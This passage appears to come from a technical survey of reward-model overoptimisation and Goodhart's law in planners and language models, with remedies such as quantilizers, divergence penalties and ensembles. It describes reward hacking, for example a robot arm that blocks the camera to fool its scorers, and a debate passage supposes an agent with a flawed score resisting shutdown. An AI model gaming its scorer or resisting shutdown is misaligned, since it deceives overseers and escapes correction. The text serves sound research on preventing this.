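Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows, as in a power law but not a normal distribution. If the error and the true value are both normal and their sum is very large, both are probably large. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very large sum is probably due to the error alone, so the score carries almost no information about $V$.

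They prove two results for a planner that accepts only plans scoring above a threshold, both assuming that the scorer's errors are independent of the plans' true values. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the average true value of the accepted plans falls back to the average for all proposals as the threshold rises. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted plans rises without limit.

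Limiting the KL divergence does not always stop a policy from exploiting the scorer's errors. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, so the chance of an error above 10,000 is one in a trillion. A policy that raises this chance to one in a thousand increases the average score by more than 10, yet its divergence from the proposals is only about 0.02. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, a divergence of 0.02 could raise their average by 0.2 at most. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors a policy can reach any average score, however high, at a divergence as close to zero as you like, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof shows that such policies exist, but they add that training might well produce a different policy.

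El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the effect of over-optimising a score depends on the tail distribution of the discrepancy between score and goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

Errors that are independent of the plans' true values can't make the winner worse on average than a random proposal, even if the errors have heavy tails, because a higher true value never reduces a plan's chance of winning. Search can do worse than no search only if large errors tend to fall on plans with low true values, as when the delivery robot's fastest plans break the parcels.

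Light-tailed errors can also mislead a hard search if they depend on a plan's true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values have a standard deviation of 1. The scorer judges exceptional plans perfectly but makes errors with standard deviation 2 on ordinary plans, those with true values between −1 and 1. A score above 6 is then about a million times more likely to come from an ordinary plan with a lucky error than from an exceptional one. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the plans that pass it tends to 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the best ordinary plans need the smallest errors to pass. Their point still holds, because hard search never finds the exceptional plans even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out a version of the theory that doesn't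 assume independence.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors by examining two open reward models for language, one small and one medium-sized. The medium-sized model's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a language model. They also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the language model's probability of producing it was about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13 from the language model and gain only about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out larger errors elsewhere.

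### Measuring overoptimisation with a gold scorer

Human ratings are too expensive to collect in the numbers needed to trace how true value changes with search. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true value. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a language model's responses against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

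The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score $R$ well, one for best-of-N and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. $\alpha$ describes how much search helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the benefit is lost. The best-of-N curve has the same shape as the delivery robot's true value. It peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance.

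For example, with the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which best-of-N reaches with about 1,400 proposals. The score returns to zero at $d = 5$, which takes about 200 billion proposals. Best-of-N can therefore lose some of its gains quite easily, but it would rarely lose all of them. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update starts from the policy the last one produced, so the changes build up.

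Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$, which corresponds to a divergence of about 10. The formula also predicted these new results well, though the test covered only one kind of task.

Larger reward models gave higher peaks and a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Increasing the language model being optimised from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made less difference than the researchers expected. The larger model started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the two scores was nearly the same. The researchers tried only two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

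Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, and also more to overoptimise. A planner's designers therefore can't assume that a divergence that is safe for one search method is safe for another. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the smaller model's score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

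Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of the curve mainly to extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart with normal noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the reward model's score, but wouldn't make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view because they found light tails in the models they tested, and independent light-tailed errors should not produce a decline. They therefore think the errors depend on the true value. Text that earns an undeserved high score may have features that also make it bad. They also allow that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models, or that the OpenAI models Gao and colleagues used had heavy tails.

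The gold model makes the experiment possible, but it is a neural network much like the ones trained to imitate it, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, so they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

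In many later systems, developers train the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true values of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The designers have $M$ comparisons, each question makes a fraction $p$ of all responses relevant, and selection can use a divergence of at most $K$. The average gain over an unselected response is then at most

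$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The formula combines two limits. First, a policy that stays within divergence $K$ of its proposals can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of the true values. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given question. The data contain no information about the others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant responses the data cover.

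More data therefore helps very slowly. If $2pM$ is 1,000, it has to rise to a trillion to double the data limit. The formula also suggests how hard to search, and Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in step with $\ln(pM)$. For best-of-N, where the divergence is close to $\ln N - 1$, the number of proposals should then grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

To test the effect of the amount of training data, they trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the pairs. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on new questions, with $N$ up to 8,192. The table shows how much of the variation each formula explained for the smallest model.

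| Gain grows with | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 99.2% |
| $\ln M$ | 99.0% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% |
| $M$ | 57.1% |

The results clearly support slow, logarithmic growth. They hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from plain $\ln M$ for this model, and $\ln M$ fitted slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger models, the square root had a small but statistically significant advantage when the labels were free of noise. The number of questions also grew with the amount of data. Every question came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 questions and the largest covered 1,000. Part of the improvement may come from the greater variety of questions.

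The theory explains a limit on gains but not the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. To show that a planner can come close to the limit, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal scorer, which rates each response at its expected true value given the comparisons. With such a scorer, the expected true value of the chosen response equals its expected score, so there is no optimizer's curse. Searching harder than the data can support is then useless but harmless. Real reward models only approximate this ideal and are likely to be furthest from it on unusual responses.

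*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where search becomes harmful. Designers can't write down exactly what they want, and training adds further errors, so the gap between the score and the goal has no known mathematical form. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimisation. The experiments with gold models count against the strongest version of this argument, since a curve fitted to gentle search predicted the results of harder search. But the researchers could fit that curve only because they had the gold score. A designer without a gold score would need people who can recognise bad plans to check samples at several levels of search.

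An agent can search harder by looking further ahead as well as by considering more proposals. Looking further ahead can also lead to worse decisions, an effect called game-tree pathology when it occurs in game search.

### Planners that do not take a strict maximum

One participant in an online debate about planners that search for high scores objected that worries like these depend on an unrealistic selection rule. Forecasts of the distant future are very uncertain, so a planner that always took the highest score would mostly be selecting noise. A sensible planner would use a soft maximum, choosing each plan with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$, like the weights in MPPI. The participant also argued that uncertainty builds up over a long plan until it outweighs small flaws in the scorer, so the planner would favour plans that keep its options open, whatever exact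 score it used.

Averaging scores reduces random errors, but not errors that recur in every forecast. Suppose the planner forecasts 100 possible futures for each plan and averages their scores. If the scorer makes a separate random error with standard deviation 1 on each future, the error in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. But if the scorer wrongly gives 3 extra points whenever the camera faces the wall, a plan that turns the camera to the wall gets those points in every future, so its average is also 3 points too high.

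A soft maximum doesn't change the share of error in the normal case either. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a soft maximum with $\lambda = 1$ chooses plans with an average score of 2 and an average true value of 1, so half of the score is still error, as with the strict maximum. The soft maximum only searches less hard, with a divergence of 1, about the same as taking the best of 6 proposals.

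It also gives little protection against rare, large errors. Suppose a planner has 10,000 proposals and the scorer rates them all correctly except one, which it overrates by 20 points. With $\lambda = 1$, that plan gets more than 99.99% of the weight. With $\lambda = 10$, it gets less than 0.1%, but the planner uses the score so little that its choices are worth only 0.1 more than a random plan. With $\lambda = 1$ and a flawless scorer, they would be worth 1 more.

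Another participant similarly replied that if a flawed score rates being switched off far below staying on, an agent with a soft maximum will resist shutdown almost as reliably as one with a strict maximum. The first participant answered that this assumes a badly flawed score, when the claim was about small flaws. But a scorer that is wrong about one plan in 10,000 would pass almost any test, and search can still find that plan. Keeping options open doesn't solve the problem, because the agent will later use those options for whatever the scorer rewards.

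Experiments give no sign that softer selection removes the problem. Aouad and colleagues repeated their test with a soft maximum over the 8,192 responses to each question, and the formula fitted almost exactly as well as it had for best-of-N. Gao and colleagues also found overoptimisation under reinforcement learning, which changes a policy gradually instead of picking the single highest-scoring response.

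The objection is strongest where overrated plans are extremely rare among the proposals. Someone in the debate compared two ways of getting a language model to write a 600-token essay in praise of a company. Sampling from the model usually gives a reasonable essay, while searching for the highest-scoring text may give the word "good" 600 times. A soft maximum over samples gives some of the same protection, because a plan's chance of being chosen depends on how often it is proposed as well as on its score. The high-scoring token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found has a probability of $e^{-1340}$, so it would have a negligible chance of selection unless $\lambda$ fell to about 0.0014. This protection lasts only while such plans stay rare, and training the proposal policy against the same scorer makes them more common.

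## Methods for protecting a planner from its scorer's errors

Designers can limit the damage from a faulty scorer by making the planner search less or discount unusually high scores. Both methods lose some of the benefit of search when the scorer is right, so designers need to know how far they can trust it. Bakshi and Bose measured this on several simulated robots and compared a range of remedies.

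### Hard search on five robot tasks

In two of the five tasks, a robot has to move forward. One robot is a runner called HalfCheetah and the other is the one-legged Hopper. Crowd workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each robot, and their choices matched the true ranking for 73% of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of the Hopper pairs. In the other three tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. A program designed to make random errors compared pairs of clips of the arm and labelled about 86–88% of them correctly.

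Bakshi and Bose also labelled some of the arm clips themselves, seeing each pair side by side in random order. One of them went through 300 drawer pairs, called 18% too close to tell, and labelled 97.6% of the rest correctly.

The tests used the MPPI planner described earlier, which averages 256 noisy variations on a cloned policy's plan. In most of them, the planner forecast outcomes with the simulator itself, so bad forecasts could not explain those failures. The table gives the true return (the total reward under the task's own formula), averaged over 10 or 20 runs, with the arm's success rate in brackets.

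| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 program labels | 898 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
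| Plate, 500 program labels | 1,111 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 (10/10) |

The scorer trained on human drawer labels had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 97%, but the worst result. Hard search against it never opened the drawer, while the cloned policy opened it every time. Human labels did better on the plate task, where hard search scored 1,066 with 300 human labels and 499 with program labels for the same pairs.

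More labels solved the problem only on the drawer task. With 2,000 program labels, harder search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but cut the plate return from 977 to 319. On the window task, search helped however many labels the scorer had, raising the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search.

The losses also appeared when the planner used a learned model of the arm's movements instead of the simulator. In that test, harder search cut the return on the drawer task from 842 to 650.

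### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Held-out accuracy is the share of labelled pairs, kept out of training, that the scorer ranks correctly. The arm clips came from runs with random noise ranging from none to a lot, so many pairs compared a competent attempt with a clumsy one. But the planner's proposals are all variations of the same plan from the same starting position, and a scorer may be unable to rank these even if it easily distinguishes competent attempts from clumsy ones.

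The scorer trained on 500 program labels for the drawer ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns. Conversely, the Hopper scorer's step scores correlated at 0.08 with the true rewards in the labelled data, but its scores for the planner's proposals correlated at 0.66 with their true returns.

The human labels seem to have failed because the labeller could not tell 55 of the 300 pairs apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result. When they kept only the pairs the labeller had decided, still ordered by true return, the drawer never opened. The samples are small, but the difference is large. The scorer apparently learned the fine distinctions the planner needs from the close pairs.

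The arm failed differently with the two kinds of labels. With program labels, it could stay in a corner that the training clips never reached and that the scorer rated highly. The scorer's estimate of the episode then rose as the true return fell. With human labels, the arm made the pulling movement about 10 cm short of the handle. The estimate fell along with the true return, because plans that scored well when the planner chose them scored worse once it replanned. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse operating in a loop.

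On the window task, random variations lowered a plan's true return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and choosing among them raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. On the other tasks, the variations lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and choosing among them with the scorers recovered only part of the loss.

### A guarantee for limited search

Bakshi and Bose proved a limit on how much a scorer's errors can cost in one planning step. Let $w_i$ be the weight of plan $i$ divided by the weight it would get if all $N$ proposals counted equally. The distance the planner has moved from equal weighting is

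$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

Equal weighting gives a distance of 0, choosing evenly among the best quarter gives $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.7, and taking the single best of 256 gives about 16. If $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the proposals, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{estimated gain} - \sigma_e\, s$$

where both gains are relative to equal weighting. The estimated gain is wrong by the average of $(w_i - 1)$ times the error of plan $i$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this average cannot exceed $\sigma_e s$. An error that is the same for every proposal has no spread and does no harm, since it doesn't affect the choice. The worst case is an error that overrates each plan in proportion to the extra weight the planner gives it.

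Suppose the 256 scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Selection | Estimated gain | Distance | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Best quarter | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Single best | 2.8 | 16 | −5.2 |

If the errors vary as much as the scores do, no way of selecting plans can guarantee a gain. If they vary less, the highest guarantee comes from weights that rise in a straight line above a cut-off,

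$$w_i = \max\big(0,\ (\hat{J}_i - c)/\lambda\big)$$

with the temperature $\lambda$ set so that $\lambda s = \sigma_e$. These are called chi-squared weights, because $s^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the planner's weights and equal ones. MPPI's usual weights rise exponentially with the score.

When Bakshi and Bose gave this rule the true spread of the errors, it did no worse than equal weighting at any of the 2,042 states they tested. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A robot that replans 150 times in an episode has many chances to reach such a state.

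The guarantee covers only the choice among proposals over the next 20 steps, so it doesn't rule out a fall on the 21st step or a loss from averaging plans that don't combine well.

### Remedies for the robot planner

A deployed planner doesn't know its scorer's error spread. Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, which someone ranks by quality. If the scorer orders a share $c$ of the pairs the same way, the estimated correlation between scores and true returns is

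$$\hat\rho = \sin\big(\pi(c - \tfrac12)\big)$$

and the error spread is $\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2}$ times the spread of the scores. The sine formula assumes that scores and true returns are jointly normal. If the scorer agrees on 75 of the 100 pairs, the estimated correlation is 0.71 and so is the factor. If it agrees on 50 or fewer, the planner stops searching and weights all proposals equally.

The table compares this calibrated rule with other methods under hard search. The cautious ensemble scores each plan as the mean of five scorers' outputs minus their standard deviation.

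| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, program labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Chi-squared weights, fixed temperature | 364 | 303 | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |
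| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |

The calibrated rule never failed on the arm tasks in the table, but it didn't improve on equal weighting there either, and the cloned policy alone did better than both. With human labels, the rule led to no search at all. It is mostly useful for finding out that a scorer isn't worth searching with. It did beat the cloned policy on Hopper, but because it is cautious, it lost some of the benefit of search on the window task. Nearly all of these tests used the true returns to rank the 100 pairs, and a real robot would not have those returns.

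A rule that set the temperature automatically, without using the 100 rankings, scored highest on the two running tasks (521 and 569). But with this rule, the agent opened the drawer in only 7 of 10 runs with program labels and in none with human labels.

Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped most. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer scorer on 250 program-labelled pairs, ran the planner with it, and used the other 250 labels on clips from those runs. Hard search then scored 834, compared with 504 when all 500 labels were used on the original clips. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, and the planner opened the drawer in all 10 runs. This is better than the cloned policy and about as good as using 2,000 labels on the original clips.

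New labels of this kind correct errors that the search has already found, but the planner may then find others, as KataGo's attackers did after each round of defence. Wang and colleagues also warn that a scorer and a policy that keep adapting to each other may end up with the same blind spots. Outside a simulator, the robot has to carry out some bad plans before anyone can label them.

The study is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed. All the robots are simulated, the scorers are small networks, and the human labels come from the two researchers. They used generative AI for the literature search, the experiment code, the derivations and the text, and say they checked all of it. The proof of the main inequality is a few lines long, so readers can check it themselves, but they can't do the same for the experiments until the researchers release the promised code.

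### Quantilizers

Bakshi and Bose's guarantee needs an estimate of the scorer's error. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer that does not need one. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution, ranked by score. A planner could do this by generating 10,000 ordinary plans, keeping the 100 with the highest scores, and picking one of them at random.

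With $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer can't choose any plan more than 100 times as often as the base distribution does. If ordinary plans cause a disaster once in a million times, the quantilizer's plans cause one at most once in 10,000 times, even if the scorer gives its highest scores to the disastrous plans. In general, the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the ordinary level. As *Embedded Agency* notes, designers can therefore treat a class of actions as safe without trusting any individual action in it.

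Best-of-N has a similar cap, because it chooses any plan at most $N$ times as often as the proposals contain it. But the quantilizer achieves a higher average score under the same cap. With normally distributed scores, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100 averages 2.51. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same cap has a higher expected score than the quantilizer. The quantilizer's cap also stays fixed as the planner generates more proposals, whereas best-of-N's cap loosens.

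The right value of $q$ depends on how much harm ordinary plans do that the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the guarantee as

$$\text{expected true value} \;\ge\; \text{expected score} - \frac{k}{q}$$

where $k$ is the average hidden harm of the base distribution. Suppose scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $k$ is 0.05. Copying ordinary plans ($q = 1$) guarantees −0.05. Picking from the top 10% guarantees $1.75 - 0.5 = 1.25$, and picking from the top 1% guarantees only $2.67 - 5 = -2.33$. A designer who underestimates $k$ will set $q$ too low.

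The guarantee also assumes that any effects the score leaves out are harmful. Some ordinary plans might instead have large hidden benefits and others equally large hidden harms, so that the average hidden harm is zero. A quantilizer might keep the harmful plans and discard the beneficial ones, and there is no limit to how much worse than the base distribution it could then do. Carey proved that in this case only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee. If hidden harms are limited and hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes either from copying the base distribution or from choosing the highest-scoring plan.

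Repeated decisions weaken the cap further. Suppose a disaster happens only if an agent takes a certain unusual action ten times in a row, and ordinary behaviour includes that action 10% of the time at each step. Ordinary behaviour then causes the disaster one time in ten billion. If the scorer overrates the action so that the action fills the top 10% at every step, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ takes it every time and the disaster is certain. The quantilizer could keep the cap by choosing a whole plan once, but then it couldn't respond to surprises. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that costs are independent.

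Carey tested quantilizers on three games with misleading scores. In one, the score for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, while the true value was how far it travelled and how long it stayed up. In another, a car had to escape a valley but scored points for being far to the right. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited it in all three games.

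The quantilizers, which learned to copy the highest-scoring human games, did better every time than the agents that maximised the score, but they did not reliably beat an agent that copied all the human games. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ was much better than plain copying, but on the car and pinball tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse. Of the three tasks, the theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the results support this only for the baselines that maximised the score.

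Quantilizers protect well against harms that are rare in the base distribution, but they don't help if ordinary plans are harmful. Someone also has to supply a good base distribution for each new task. For a planner built around a cloned policy, the base distribution is that policy.

### KL and chi-squared penalties

Developers who train language models usually limit search by subtracting a penalty from the score. The model maximises

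$$E[\text{score}] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is its KL divergence from the original model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each response its original probability times $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. This is the same rule as MPPI's weights, with $\beta$ as the temperature, so the robot planner had a KL penalty all along.

A KL penalty discourages responses that the original model would almost never produce, but a large enough error outweighs it, as Kwa and colleagues proved for heavy-tailed errors. A chi-squared penalty is harder to outweigh because its weights rise linearly with the score, while the KL penalty's rise exponentially. In the earlier example of 10,000 plans, where the scorer overrates a single one by 20 points, a planner with $\beta = 1$ almost always chooses that plan under exponential weights, but about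 0.2% of the time under chi-squared weights. This protection sacrifices little quality if the scorer is right, since chi-squared weights then gain 0.82 standard deviations over a random plan, compared with 1 for exponential weights. With an error of 1,000 points, the planner would still choose the overrated plan about 10% of the time under chi-squared weights.

The advantage was smaller in practice. On the robot tasks, Bakshi and Bose found that the two kinds of weights gave similar true returns when the planner moved the same distance with each. They conclude that chi-squared weights help mainly by making the planner move less.

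It also matters that the penalty applies to a whole distribution of choices. *When to use quantilization* points out that if a planner instead penalizes each plan for being unusual and takes the one with the best total, it still settles on a single plan, which might contain any amount of hidden harm.

### Pessimistic best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used a chi-squared penalty to repair best-of-N selection for language models. Their analysis starts from the scorer's average squared error on ordinary responses, $\varepsilon^2$. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of an ideal policy by at most about

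$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

Here $C$ measures how rarely the original model produces the responses the ideal policy would choose. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response, while the second grows because the sample is also more likely to include a badly overrated one.

The earlier case of a scorer that is wrong about one plan in 10,000 shows where the square root comes from. If that plan is worth 0 and the scorer rates it at 1, the average squared error is 0.0001, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. The second term is then 0.1 with 100 proposals, but it rises to 1 with 10,000, because best-of-N will probably draw the bad plan. Huang and colleagues proved that a loss of this size is unavoidable for best-of-N in some problems. Designers may not be able to tell how many proposals are too many, since the right $N$ can differ from one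 question to the next.

Their method first draws $N$ responses and uses the scores to find the cut-off for the chi-squared weights. It then draws a fresh set and goes through them one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. The strength of the penalty no longer depends on $N$, so drawing more responses brings the result closer to the intended distribution without selecting more strongly for high scores.

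If $\beta$ is well chosen, the shortfall is at most about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, and no method can guarantee much better. Best-of-N can guarantee only a shortfall of at most about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even with the ideal $N$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 and a small $C$, these bounds are roughly 0.001 for the pessimistic method and 0.01 for best-of-N. The pessimistic method needs about 1,000 samples to reach its bound, and best-of-N needs about 100. The ideal $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which designers usually don't know, so they have to tune $\beta$.

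In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while that of the pessimistic method did not fall. However, the pessimistic method may work less well for a robot planner because it draws a single plan instead of averaging. Bakshi and Bose found that drawing a single plan did worse than averaging on the HalfCheetah and drawer tasks.

Plain best-of-N on robot actions can fail even with few proposals. In another test by Bakshi and Bose, a scorer trained on 500 pairs chose among noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. Taking the highest-scoring of 16 gave a drawer return of 530, while taking one noisy action at random gave 755. With 2,000 pairs, selection helped at every $N$ they tried.

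### Ensembles

Penalties of this kind treat all unusual plans with the same suspicion, while an ensemble is meant to pick out the plans that its scorers disagree about. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. They then tried three ways of combining the scores:

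- the mean
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance

Suppose a plan is worth 0, and four scorers rate it 0 while the fifth rates it 10. The mean is 2, so a planner could still exploit the error. The lowest score is 0. The variance is 16, so subtracting half of it from the mean gives −6.

As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger "gold" reward model stood in for true human preferences. Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels in some tests, because people often disagree about such comparisons. For best-of-N, they used up to 12,500 responses per question. The two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, while taking the mean led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. The final gold score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

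Under reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong to prevent overoptimisation, and the trained model's final performance suffered.

Four or five reward models worked about equally well, and better than three. Coste and colleagues consider the extra resources modest because each model is a fine-tuned copy of an existing one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues against this, since running several large models takes extra memory and computation, and looks for a way to estimate uncertainty from one. A planner that scores 256 proposals with five models needs 1,280 evaluations at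 every step. Subtracting the disagreement between models can also break the independence axiom, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

On the robot arm, the cautious ensemble helped on the drawer task with program labels, but it barely helped with human labels and did not help on the plate task. Bakshi and Bose's explanation is that the scorers disagree about states far from their training data, where the penalty works, but agree when the planner exploits small errors among similar plans. Coste and colleagues also tested only one kind of task, so the studies' results may differ as much because of the task as because of the method.

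### Small plan spaces

Designers can also restrict which plans the planner may propose. If a warehouse robot can choose only among 50 approved routines, people can test every one. However, the robot will never find a better routine that nobody thought of.

A restriction without such testing protects only against errors on the plans it excludes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a small calculation comparing an unrestricted best-of-N search with a restricted policy that can shift the probabilities of a few outputs only by adjusting one limited parameter. Without any optimisation, the average true reward is 0.31.

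When the scorer overrates two rare, bad outputs, best-of-N climbs to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as $N$ grows, while the restricted policy finishes at 0.60. When the scorer instead overrates an output that was already common, the restricted policy drops to 0.04, even though its score is 0.87. The restriction didn't help in this case because the policy could still produce the overrated output.

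### Errors that every scorer shares

Suppose five scorers learn from clips filmed by one camera, and the arm can block the camera's view of the drawer. When the view is blocked, the labellers judge some clips successful although the drawer stayed shut. The scorers might then rate a plan that blocks the view 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 when its true value is 0. The lowest rating is 7, and the mean minus the standard deviation is 7.4. A planner using either of these cautious scores would still choose this plan over one that opens the drawer in full view and that all five scorers rate at 6.

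Scorers trained on the same labels share many errors. In Bakshi and Bose's study, disagreement within the ensemble understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues state the general point in the title of their 2024 paper, *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

Calibration can fail for the same reason. Bakshi and Bose repeated their calibration using a person's rankings of the 100 pairs instead of the true returns. When that person had also labelled the training clips, the planner relied too heavily on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher ranked the pairs, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer in every run.

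Part of the problem was that both people called about 70% of the pairs too close to tell. The remaining pairs were the easy ones, so the scorer looked better than it was. Correcting for the number of these ties raised the first person's result to 10 of 10. The correction would not help with the blocked camera, where the labeller is confident but wrong.

Quantilizers and divergence penalties offer some protection because they limit unusual plans whether or not the scorers agree about them. A quantilizer will rarely block the camera if ordinary plans almost never do, but if one ordinary plan in ten does, the cap for $q = 0.01$ gives no protection. MONA, the training method that relies on an overseer's foresight, removes the incentive to set up a trick over several steps, but an overseer who misjudges the blocked view will still approve blocking the camera.

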